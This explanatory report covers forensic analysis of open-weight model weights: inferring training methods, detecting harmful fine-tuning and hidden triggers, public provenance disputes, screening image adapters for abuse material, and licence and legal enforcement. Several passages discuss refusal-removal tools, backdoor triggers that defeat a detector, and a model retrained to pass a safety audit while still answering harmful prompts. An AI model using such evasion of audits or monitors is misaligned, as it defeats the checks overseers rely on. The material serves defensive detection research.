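Researchers can also train a classifier on the weights of models whose history they know. Most of this work predicts what data a maker used, not which method. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, trained thousands of LoRAs and then trained several kinds of network to read them. The table compares the best of these with a plain network that read the raw factors B and A:

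| Prediction | Plain network | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Facial attributes of the person an image model learned | 72% | 91% |
| Which of ten kinds of object were in the training images | 50% | 90% |
| How many kinds were in them | 21% | 73% |
| Which of 19 sources of exam questions a language model learned | 52% | 62.5% |

The plain network did badly because many different pairs of factors give the same update. A network that saw only singular values was best at judging how many kinds of object the images showed, but it scored only 66% at naming them. Apparently, the amount of training data affects the size of an update and the content of the data affects its direction.

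Language data seems harder to recognize than images. *W2T* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for facial attributes but only 0.61 for the emotions in a language model's training text. The method predicted adapter performance much better, and its predicted scores on a science test had a correlation of 0.99 with the real ones. Rane identified a LoRA's subject area more often from its outputs (64%) than from statistics of its weights (42%). Ye and colleagues found that the spread of a LoRA's changes across matrix types depended on the dataset and hardly at all on the base model, but they tested only two datasets and two base models.

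The strongest results concern a narrower question, whether a maker trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, present a method called TRACE. The examiner first trains reference models from the same base, some on harmful compliance and others on refusals or ordinary tasks. The method averages the references' weight differences into a harmful prototype μ_C and a harmless one μ_N, then finds the non-negative amounts of each that best fit the suspect's difference:

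ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful examples, but it isn't an estimate of that share. In 760 test models built from four bases, the rank correlation between the score and the share was at least 0.986 for every base.

Bao and colleagues checked that the score reflects more than the presence of harmful prompts by training pairs of models on the same prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.99. It also worked when the references were LoRAs and the suspect was a full fine-tune, or the reverse. The score is a useful complement to a rank test because it gives some information about the purpose of training whether or not the maker used LoRA.

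TRACE needs about four to eight reference models of each kind for every base model, and Bao and colleagues tested it only on supervised training. Its AUROC was 0.23, worse than guessing, on models with a hidden trigger that makes them produce toxic text, a type of modification absent from its references. Adding references with such triggers raised the AUROC only to 0.72.

Paul found an even worse failure with 38 adapters of one small Llama model. A classifier trained to recognize harmful DPO training scored an AUROC of 1.00 on other DPO adapters, but it rated every adapter built without training as less altered than every DPO adapter. A classifier whose training set included such adapters separated them perfectly from DPO adapters, so the first classifier failed because its training set had no examples of that method.

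The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. All the normal adapters came from supervised training and all the harmful ones from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two algorithms apart. The comparison between two harmful aims within DPO avoids this problem, but it had only five test adapters. These shared their random seed and settings with the adapters used to train the classifier, and many differed from them only in how long they were trained.

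A classifier for public models therefore has to recognize when a model is unlike anything in its training set. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of screening image adapters for child abuse material, tests this. It trains a classifier for apparent age on harmless face adapters, then applies it to adapters with unrelated content, where a usable screen should abstain. An examiner could test a classifier of modification methods the same way, by leaving one method out of its training.

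### No joint test of the five methods

No published study appears to have tested whether LoRA, full fine-tuning, orthogonalization, merging and distillation can all be told apart in unlabelled models. Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark contains fine-tunes, continued pretraining and a model derived from a merge, but it has no orthogonalized models and doesn't separate LoRA from full fine-tuning. Hurtado's collection contains orthogonalized models, fine-tunes and merges, but the audit tests only whether a model has lost its refusals.

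Two projects treat the modification method as a property of the link between models, but neither tries to infer it from weights. *Benchmarking Recommendation, Classification, and Tracing Based on Hugging Face Knowledge Graph* (2025) labels links as adapter, fine-tune, merge or quantization, but its task is to identify the parent given the label. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* lists the type of transformation among the mostly missing details that future methods should recover.

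The full eight-step procedure therefore has no measured error rate, and good results on individual steps don't guarantee a correct verdict. If a model passes through four steps and each gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 66% of the time. Testing the full procedure would require models with known histories, including some with mixed histories and some made by methods outside the five.

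### Disguised weights

Direct comparison fails at step 1 if a maker has disguised a model by reordering or rescaling its weights without changing its behaviour.

Invariant statistics are quantities that such changes don't affect. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors. Reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change them, because reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length. Rescaling a matrix does change them, so an examiner who suspects rescaling needs a different quantity, such as a product of matrices in which the changes cancel. Origin Tracer, for example, uses the product of the value and output matrices.

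*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* handles both rescaling and reordering of the embedding matrix. The method derives an orthogonal matrix from the two models' embeddings and searches for the reordering that gives it the largest trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). Multiplying the suspect's embedding matrix by a positive number doesn't affect the orthogonal matrix. Reordering the suspect's coordinates changes which reordering the search finds, but not the largest trace. An examiner could also use the reordering it finds to put the residual stream's coordinates back in order.

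Another approach compares how the models process inputs. *FNF* describes a fingerprint, based on internal activity, that still linked related models after the weights had been reordered and then rescaled.

After identifying the base in one of these ways, an examiner still needs the two models' weights in matching order, because most tests for the method use their difference, ΔW. However, an examiner can detect a full-strength orthogonalization without the base model, because it leaves a direction along which none of the edited matrices writes. Reordering or rescaling the residual stream's coordinates changes that direction but doesn't eliminate it.

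Reordered weights alone don't prove that a maker was hiding something, because the usual GGUF converter also reorders some matrices. Invariant statistics offer little protection against a maker who retrains the model to pass a specific test. Hurtado did this with a small Qwen model. The retrained model passed the audit but gave unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 0.59 to 0.58.

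## Disputes in which weight comparisons served as evidence

Public accusations about open-weight models have mostly been that one model, or one editing tool, came from another. The accusers usually measured a similarity and argued that it was too high to have arisen independently. The strength of this evidence depends on how unrelated models score on the same measure, which the accusers didn't always check before publishing.

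### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleges that Huawei used upcycling, which means starting a larger model from a smaller model's weights and training it further.

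Their measure is the curve of standard deviations across layers that modelDNA later adopted. For the four attention matrices, Pangu's curves had these correlations with Qwen's:

| Matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. A baseline this far above zero suggests that the curves of unrelated models share broad trends with depth. If a common trend accounts for half the variance of each of two curves and the rest is independent, their correlation is 0.5.

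The 0.927 is well outside the usual range, but that range may be the wrong comparison. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9. Yoon and colleagues regard that spread as natural variation, which they would expect even among models that share infrastructure and methods. A team that closely imitated Qwen's recipe might therefore get near 0.9 without copying any weights. The correlation for Pangu's query matrices is within the Qwen family's range. Twelve models also give only 66 pairs, too few to show how often independent models would reach 0.927.

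The method recognized known derivatives. The curves of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct are almost identical to those of its base, and the curves of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B still strongly resemble those of the dense model from which Alibaba upcycled it. The upcycled model is the closest parallel to the accusation. Yoon and colleagues also found that Pangu's MLP curves resembled Qwen2.5-14B's, while those of another Qwen mixture-of-experts model did not. They call the probability of such a match arising independently "extremely low" but don't calculate it, and one contrasting pair isn't enough to estimate it.

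Yoon and colleagues make one circular argument. They take the match between Pangu and Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reports using for Pangu. The match would prove this only if Pangu came from Qwen, which is what they use the match to show.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. None of these points explains the correlation, because borrowed code wouldn't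 normally produce matching weights and the choice of chip doesn't show which weights the training started from.

HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found it still accessible through the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the calculations, and that people argued for days over a score of 0.927 until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models.

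Later research has tested HonestAGI's method more than the accusation. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* reports that the method reached 0.996 accuracy on LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognizing related language models. However, the benchmark omits some kinds of derivation, such as models scaled up from smaller ones, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the alleged upcycling. In a separate set of 25 models, the paper lists Pangu Pro MoE as being of "unclear origin".

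The paper's method would suit this dispute better, because it can distinguish models that share weights from models that only share a training recipe. The researchers tested this by training four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models matched when they had the same starting point but not when they had different ones, even if they were trained on the same data.

The method can also detect a relationship despite the two main complications in Pangu's case, which are upcycling and a tokenizer that differs from Qwen's. It linked the upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to its dense parent with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. To reproduce the tokenizer change, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer, discarded its embedding matrix and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the match with the original was not significant. After 3.3 billion, the method correctly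 paired 828 of the 896 coordinates of the residual stream, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

HonestAGI's measurements support only the conclusion that the standard deviations of the attention matrices vary with depth more similarly in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B than they usually do in unrelated models. Yoon and colleagues go much further, alleging fabrication in Huawei's technical report and misconduct by its staff. A correlation between standard deviations cannot establish what the staff knew or intended.

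### Reflection-70B

According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Reflection-70B was marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, until community members compared weights and showed that the claims didn't hold up. Its declared base was Meta's Llama 3.1, but its weights were closer to those of the earlier Llama 3. The maker blamed a faulty upload.

This kind of claim is easier to test than the one against Huawei. The two candidate bases have the same matrix shapes, so anyone can subtract each one's weights from the released model's and see which leaves the smaller or simpler difference. Each candidate serves as a control for the other, so the test doesn't require knowing how similar unrelated models usually are.

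Comparing the weights could establish which model the uploaded file came from, but not whether the maker had named the wrong base deliberately or whether a different file existed that matched the description. A maker who says the wrong file was uploaded can answer the second question by publishing the other file, which examiners can then compare in the same way. Confirming or refuting the advertised performance requires running the model.

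### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required models trained from scratch, and the first evaluation was due that month.

Ko compared the models' normalization vectors. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports an alleged similarity of 96.8% in some sections, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the original figure as a cosine similarity of 0.99.

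For most matrices, a cosine of 0.99 would be close to proof, because unrelated weights score near zero. Normalization weights are different. They start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so the products in the cosine don't cancel out. Here are two invented vectors whose ups and downs have nothing in common:

```
               model A                    model B
weights        0.9   1.1   0.9   1.1      0.9   0.9   1.1   1.1
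minus mean    −0.1   0.1  −0.1   0.1     −0.1  −0.1   0.1   0.1
```

The cosine between the two weight vectors is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. After subtracting each vector's mean, the cosine is exactly zero. This second cosine is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two vectors vary together.

If two unrelated vectors both have mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine is about m²/(m² + s²). A standard deviation of 10% of the mean gives 0.99, and one of 18% gives 0.97. Both figures alleged against Upstage could therefore arise without copying.

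Upstage replied the next day. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a public session for about 70 people from industry and government and, according to Digital Today, disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). He called the similarity a statistical illusion and said that normalization vectors naturally look alike in independent models.

That argument was sound, but two of Kim's others were weaker. He said the disputed weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996% was completely different. The percentage is plausible, since two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 47 layers come to about 385,000 out of 100 billion. But the small size of the part Ko compared is not evidence about the rest. Kim also said Solar shares only about 80,000 (41%) of its 196,000 vocabulary entries with the other model, while related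 tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This is good evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows a developer can put a new tokenizer on an existing model.

Sionic AI later repeated the comparison with controls. The controls were INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model whose residual stream has the same width. The table gives each pair's results at the layer where its cosine was highest.

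| Pair | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

By this measure, Solar Open is as unrelated to GLM as Phi is. Chance alone produces correlations of around 0.016, positive or negative, between vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a correlation of 0.02 is unremarkable.

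Comparing different layers supported the same conclusion. In a derivative, layer 10 should resemble the original's layer 10 much more than it resembles the original's layer 30, but matching layers of Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and mismatched layers had 0.94.

Sionic AI also considered whether INTELLECT-3 scored so high only because its makers had frozen the normalization vectors, but training had changed up to 96% of the values in the early layers and about 0.1% in the deepest. The correlation stayed near 1 throughout, so the comparison would almost certainly have detected an ordinary fine-tune of GLM.

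A disguised derivative might not show a high Pearson correlation, because reordering the coordinates of the residual stream lowers it to about zero while the raw cosine stays high. Solar and GLM show the same pattern. Sionic AI therefore concludes that the question can't be decided from normalization vectors alone, and recommends methods that use more of the model.

Training records can help close this gap. If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, its earliest checkpoints would resemble GLM more than the finished model does, because training would have had less time to change them. A model trained from scratch should begin with random weights and a high loss. The records came from the accused company, so they are most useful if outsiders can check that the saved checkpoints lead to the released model.

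Ko apologized on 3 January. He said he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before further internal and cross-verification, because the model was a subject of national discussion. On 15 January the science ministry announced that Upstage had advanced to the next round.

### Naver's vision encoder

Naver Cloud, another team in the same project, faced a similar accusation with a different result. It concerned the vision encoder of HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, the part that turns images into vectors for the language model. Newsspace (2026) reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98% with those of an Alibaba Qwen encoder.

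The similarity remained after the means were subtracted, so the explanation that cleared Solar Open doesn't apply here. In its reported reply, Naver didn't dispute the match. In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, a company representative calls the encoder a tool compatible with the foundation model and says Naver could switch to its own encoder later.

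Comparing the weights had established where the encoder came from, so the remaining argument was about whether a model that reuses one component counts as built "from scratch". Whoever sets the rules has to decide that. The Asia Business Daily reports that the government judged that the model did not meet its criteria for independence and eliminated Naver in the first round.

### Heretic and Reaper

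In 2026 a dispute arose over Reaper, a tool for removing refusals from HauhauCS, a developer whose 22 uncensored models have more than five million downloads a month in total. DreamFast (2026), in *reaper-abliteration analysis*, claims that Reaper is a disguised copy of Heretic, the open-source search tool described earlier, and that it was released under a different licence without Heretic's copyright notices. DreamFast publishes models made with Heretic and so has an interest in the dispute.

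Most of the evidence is source code. HauhauCS had briefly published Reaper as a Python package and later removed it, but DreamFast recovered six of its eight releases from the package index's servers. These are some of the similarities that DreamFast reports:

- All seven of Heretic's module files have the same names in Reaper, as do 31 functions and methods.
- Of the 32 phrases that Heretic uses to recognize a refusal, 30 occur unchanged in Reaper, including fragments such as "violat" and the ungrammatical "i an ai".
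- A comment in Reaper explains that its list of phrases has a certain format so that it "does not duplicate line-for-line with any fork".

Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, examined the recovered code and said he was certain that Reaper was plagiarized. He too has an obvious stake, but anyone can check the files. Some of the similarities are weak evidence, since two tools for the same task may well use the same libraries and name a function "generate", but the copied fragments are much harder to explain as coincidence.

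DreamFast also compared weights and found that, for Qwen3-4B, the changes in HauhauCS's model had a median cosine similarity of 0.966 with those in an already published Heretic model. New runs of Heretic on the same base model reached at most 0.862 when compared with HauhauCS's changes. DreamFast also reports an R² of 0.926, which adds little because it is close to the square of 0.966.

These numbers support the claim about the tool less directly than they seem to. If HauhauCS had run a copy of Heretic independently, the result should resemble the published model about as much as new Heretic runs resemble HauhauCS's model. The closer match points to that particular published model. Of the 57 tensors compared, 50 had a cosine above 0.9 and the other seven were near zero, and DreamFast suggests that HauhauCS kept about 50 of the published edits. That would be evidence that edits were copied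 from the published model, whatever tool HauhauCS used.

Two people who edit the same base model with the same prompts and settings could get nearly identical results, which may also explain the similarity. Reaper's default prompts are the same as Heretic's. The best control would be models made from those prompts with unrelated tools, since new Heretic runs show only how much Heretic's own search varies.

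The link between Reaper and the published models is also an inference. DreamFast says that HauhauCS never publicly named the tool used to make them, and assumes it was Reaper because of the package's author details and the timing of its releases. The recovered code therefore shows more about Reaper than about how HauhauCS made any particular model.

DreamFast presents HauhauCS's side only through earlier comments. Asked about the method, HauhauCS described it as "my own private methods and tools", and said elsewhere that the approach differs between architectures. DreamFast replies that the recovered code contains known techniques in varying combinations. A private method could also combine known techniques in varying ways, so this reply doesn't contradict HauhauCS's statement about architectures. DreamFast also reports that Reaper's GitHub page is gone.

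### What decided the cases

| Case | Reported similarity | Comparison on the same measure | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu and Qwen | 0.927 | Mostly 0.3–0.7, up to 0.9 within the Qwen family | Huawei's denial |
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.99 | 0.99 for an unrelated model | Training logs and checkpoints |
| HauhauCS and Heretic | 0.966 | At most 0.862 for new Heretic runs | Recovered source code |

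A background distribution of similarities between unrelated models would have prevented the accusation against Upstage. Before posting, Ko could have made a single comparison with Phi, which shows that a cosine of 0.99 between normalization vectors is ordinary. In the Pangu case, the background distribution supports the accusation, but it lacks the most relevant controls, which are independent models trained with a recipe like Qwen's.

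Upstage's records shifted the argument from a statistic to the model's history, and the dispute was over in three days. Only the accused developer can supply such records, and it may have commercial reasons to withhold them, so refusing to publish them is weak evidence of copying.

Like the Reaper case, an earlier dispute did not depend mainly on weights. In June 2024, users accused the makers of Llama3-V, a model that reads images, of copying another called MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* describes how questioners asked for the modern characters corresponding to rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Few developers would train a model on such material, so an unrelated model was unlikely to answer correctly. This method requires knowing an unusual subject that the original model had learned, and outsiders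 often don't. Ordinary questions are a poor substitute because independently trained models often give nearly identical answers to them.

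## Using the evidence to enforce licences, platform rules and laws

Enforcing a rule against a released model requires proving the fact the rule depends on. For most current rules, that fact is the model's origin or its effect, and it rarely matters whether the maker used LoRA, full fine-tuning or a merge.

| Rule | Fact to prove | Can weights prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms for derivatives | The model descends from the licensed one | Usually |
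| Licence terms for models trained on outputs | The maker trained on the licensed model's outputs | Not by direct comparison |
| Platform bans on abusive models | What the model can produce | Partly |
| EU duties for people who modify models | How much computation the maker used, or how much the model changed | Rarely |
| Bans on models from a particular country | The model descends from one made there | Usually, if the buyer can get the weights |

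### Licences

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who uses Llama 4 to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model and then distributes that model must start its name with "Llama". This requirement covers LoRA and full fine-tuning, and almost certainly merging and orthogonalization, since both create a new model from Llama's weights. Meta would only have to show that the model descends from Llama. It might not need to identify the exact parent, because evidence that fits two Llama versions equally well would be enough if both carried the same condition.

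The clause also applies to models improved with Llama's "outputs or results". A Qwen model trained on Llama 4's answers would need the Llama name too, although comparing its weights with Llama's would show no relationship. To enforce the clause, Meta would need evidence from the model's outputs or training records.

Meta has changed these terms over time, so the licence version can matter. In the Llama 3 licence, the naming clause covered models made with the Llama materials and didn't mention outputs, which a separate clause restricted. By Llama 3.2, Meta had added outputs to the naming clause.

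Llama 2's terms were stricter. According to a summary hosted by Mintlify, a documentation service, licensees could not use the model to improve other large language models, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. A weight comparison could therefore clear an accused developer by showing that its model descends from Llama 2. It couldn't prove a breach, because unrelated weights don't show whether Llama 2 was used to improve the model.

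Google's terms of use for Gemma 3 define a derivative in more detail. They cover modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs, including by training on synthetic data that Gemma generated. To show that a distilled model is a derivative, Google would have to show what its maker was trying to achieve as well as what the maker trained it on. The terms also require people who distribute modified files to mark them as modified. An examiner can determine exactly which files were modified by comparing their hashes with those of Google's release.

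Proof that one model descends from another doesn't settle a licence claim. The Llama 4 licence has extra terms for the very largest companies, but these don't apply to someone who received the model inside a finished product, and a weight file doesn't show how its owner got the model. The owner may also have downloaded a copy from a third party without accepting Meta's terms. In that case Meta might have to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

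### Screening adapters for child abuse imagery

Platform rules depend more on what a model does. A ban on models for making child sexual abuse material applies whether or not the uploader used LoRA. Moderators often can't run a suspect model to check, because producing the image may itself be a crime. The problem is growing quickly. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) cites 67,000 reports of AI-generated material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

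Uploaders' descriptions are not much help. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 image LoRAs on a large hosting platform. Only 21% came with a detailed record of their training settings, and uploaders control what such records contain.

The institute's researchers therefore look for the subject of the training in the adapter's weights. They start from a simplified LoRA that has learned one subject:

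ΔW = γwaᵀ

For an input x, this change adds γ(aᵀx)w to the matrix's output. The row a determines which inputs the change acts on, the column w is what it adds, and γ is its strength. An uploader can pick a new trigger word, which changes a, or rescale the adapter, which changes γ. But an adapter that still produces the same subject should still add something close to w. In this simplified case, w is the leading left singular vector of ΔW, apart from its length and sign.

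The screening has three steps:

1. Take the leading left singular vector of ΔW in each of a fixed set of cross-attention matrices, through which the text prompt influences the image. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 there are 16 of them, and their vectors together contain 12,480 numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on these numbers, using harmless adapters with known subjects.
3. Apply the classifier to uploaded adapters, without generating any images.

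The researchers never trained or handled an abusive adapter. They used the apparent age of ordinary faces as a legal stand-in, and varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random so that the classifier couldn't rely on a fixed recipe. These are the main results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of seven kinds of subject an adapter learned (957 adapters) | AUROC 0.976 |
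| Whether the faces were of children, youths or adults (300 adapters) | AUROC 0.993 |
| The same, with age hidden behind a trigger word (60 adapters) | AUROC 0.83 overall, 0.96 for children |
| Confident age verdicts on adapters that had nothing to do with age | 0 of 627 |
| Rank, learning rate or optimizer | 0.43–0.55, about chance |

The paper compares the trigger-word result with a chance level of 0.33, which applies to accuracy with three classes. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the score of 0.68 for youths in that test is closer to chance than the paper's comparison implies, though the result for children remains strong.

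On 270 adapters trained on both child and adult faces, the probability the screen gave to "child" rose with the share of child images in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the difference between method and effect. The vectors that identified the subject almost perfectly contained next to no information about how the maker had trained the adapter. However, the singular values alone, which an examiner would use to study the method, also identified the kind of subject with an AUROC of 0.959, so the evidence of method and effect is not completely separate.

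*Evaluation without Generation* describes an alternative that feeds random noise into the image model with the adapter attached and records the internal activations, without producing an image. When the institute's researchers compared the two methods, the activation method did slightly better on the seven kinds of subject (0.986 against 0.976) and worse on age (0.967 against 0.993). Combining both raised the score on the seven kinds to at least 0.993.

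A platform could not use the age classifier alone to remove adapters, because it would also flag an adapter that a parent trained on family photos. The platform would need to detect sexual content as well, and nobody has tested the combination on abusive adapters. The researchers state that their results don't guarantee success on such adapters, and they withhold details of two evasion techniques that were moderately effective. They propose using the screen as one layer of moderation, which could determine what reviewers look at first.

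Each base model also needs its own classifier, so the platform has to identify the base before screening an adapter. If the uploader has merged the adapter into a full model, the platform must first subtract the base weights. Rounding should distort the leading vector less than the weaker ones, but the paper tested only separate adapters.

### Watching a change while the model runs

The same decomposition can help a company that hosts modified language models. The right vectors v₁, v₂, … of ΔW correspond to the cue a. While the model runs, the host can compute v₁ᵀx for the input x to each changed matrix and flag requests with unusually large values. If a maker has trained in a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, the value could stay low on ordinary requests and jump when someone uses the trigger. The host needs the base model and the modified model, but none of the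 maker's training data.

Such a monitor shows that the modification is active, but a person still has to work out whether its effect is harmful. The monitor should work best when a few directions dominate the change. In a full fine-tune spread over several hundred directions, no single cue may stand out.

Bao and colleagues' TRACE comes closer to what a platform rule needs, because it scores how closely a weight difference resembles training on harmful compliance. It worked across LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the platform wouldn't have to identify the method first. Knowing the method wouldn't settle whether a model broke the rule anyway, since the same method can serve different aims. DreamFast gives the example of an orthogonalization aimed at neutral hedging.

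### EU duties for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change is significant if the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

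The sources differ on how decisive the rule of thumb is. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it more like the whole test, since modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold.

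A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original's training computation uses a fixed figure instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The guidelines by the European Commission (2025) have an annex with two ways to estimate computation, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. The usual hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that speed actually used. The usual architecture estimate is

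operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with seven billion weights would have to be trained on about 800 billion tokens to reach the threshold of a third of 10²³ operations. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens would use roughly one eight-thousandth of that compute, which helps explain why the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

An examiner can count the weights but not the tokens, and the size of ΔW is a poor substitute. Steps in training can cancel out. A hundred equal steps in one direction move the weights as far as 10,000 steps in random directions. Different methods also have very different costs, as these cases show:

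| Modification | Change in the weights | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength orthogonalization of Gemma 4 12B | About 1.6% | None |
| Averaging a base with a public fine-tune that differs from it by 25% | 12.5% | None by the person who merges them |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B's reinforcement-learning stage | 0.2% | Generating and scoring many answers, then training on them |

The smallest change in the table probably took the most computation, so the size of a change isn't a reliable measure of the computation used to make it. A LoRA's rank isn't either, because a maker can train a rank-16 adapter on any number of tokens.

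The weights can sometimes show that a maker did no training that could count towards the threshold, as when a release exactly matches a merge of public models or the base model with one direction removed. The inquiry could still continue if the Commission looked beyond computation, since removing a model's refusals takes almost no computation but could arguably change its systemic risk.

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those providers a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request documents from providers and evaluate their models, so it can ask for the training logs that an outside examiner lacks.

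### Bans on Chinese models in US government work

In a report published on 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe how a company can download a Chinese model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider these derivatives far harder to trace than equipment. As Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive infrastructure functions. They also want a standard for documenting where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product.

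Such a ban depends on a model's descent, which is what weight comparisons are best at establishing. An agency that received the files of a renamed Qwen fine-tune could identify the base in minutes. The hard cases depend on how the rule is worded. For example, an examiner can measure that the Rio model described earlier is roughly 60% Nex and 40% Qwen, but lawmakers have to decide what share of Chinese weights would make a merged model Chinese.

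The agency also has to get the model's weights. The chairmen's best-known example is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor, which Anysphere built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen write that this became public only after "an independent developer identified the underlying model". Composer 2 is proprietary, so a customer who uses it through Cursor has no weights to compare. A procurement contract could require the supplier to give an inspector access to the weights, but the inspector would also have to check that the service runs those files.

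The US government already has one narrower rule of this kind. In an order made public in October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The notice, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) calls tracking these products a major challenge.

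A weight comparison could mislead an agency that applied this order. DeepSeek's R1-distilled models would match Qwen or Llama, whichever DeepSeek started from. To recognize later derivatives such as DeepScaleR, the agency would have to compare them with the distilled models too. If a third party trained an American model on R1's answers, comparing weights would not connect it to DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether the order covers such a model.

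A mistaken finding could force a company to replace a model it was allowed to use. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to another model almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A supplier wrongly accused of using a banned base model would want a chance to contest the result before having to replace the model.

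Other proposals rely on disclosure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, describes a plan to require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. An amendment posted on the House Rules Committee's site would entitle the Defense Department to a machine-readable bill of materials within 48 hours of a request. These disclosures are only as accurate as the supplier's knowledge. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research that found country-of-origin labels can hide the models further up the supply chain. A supplier could pass on such a label in good faith, and comparing weights is one way to catch the error.

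### Expert evidence in court

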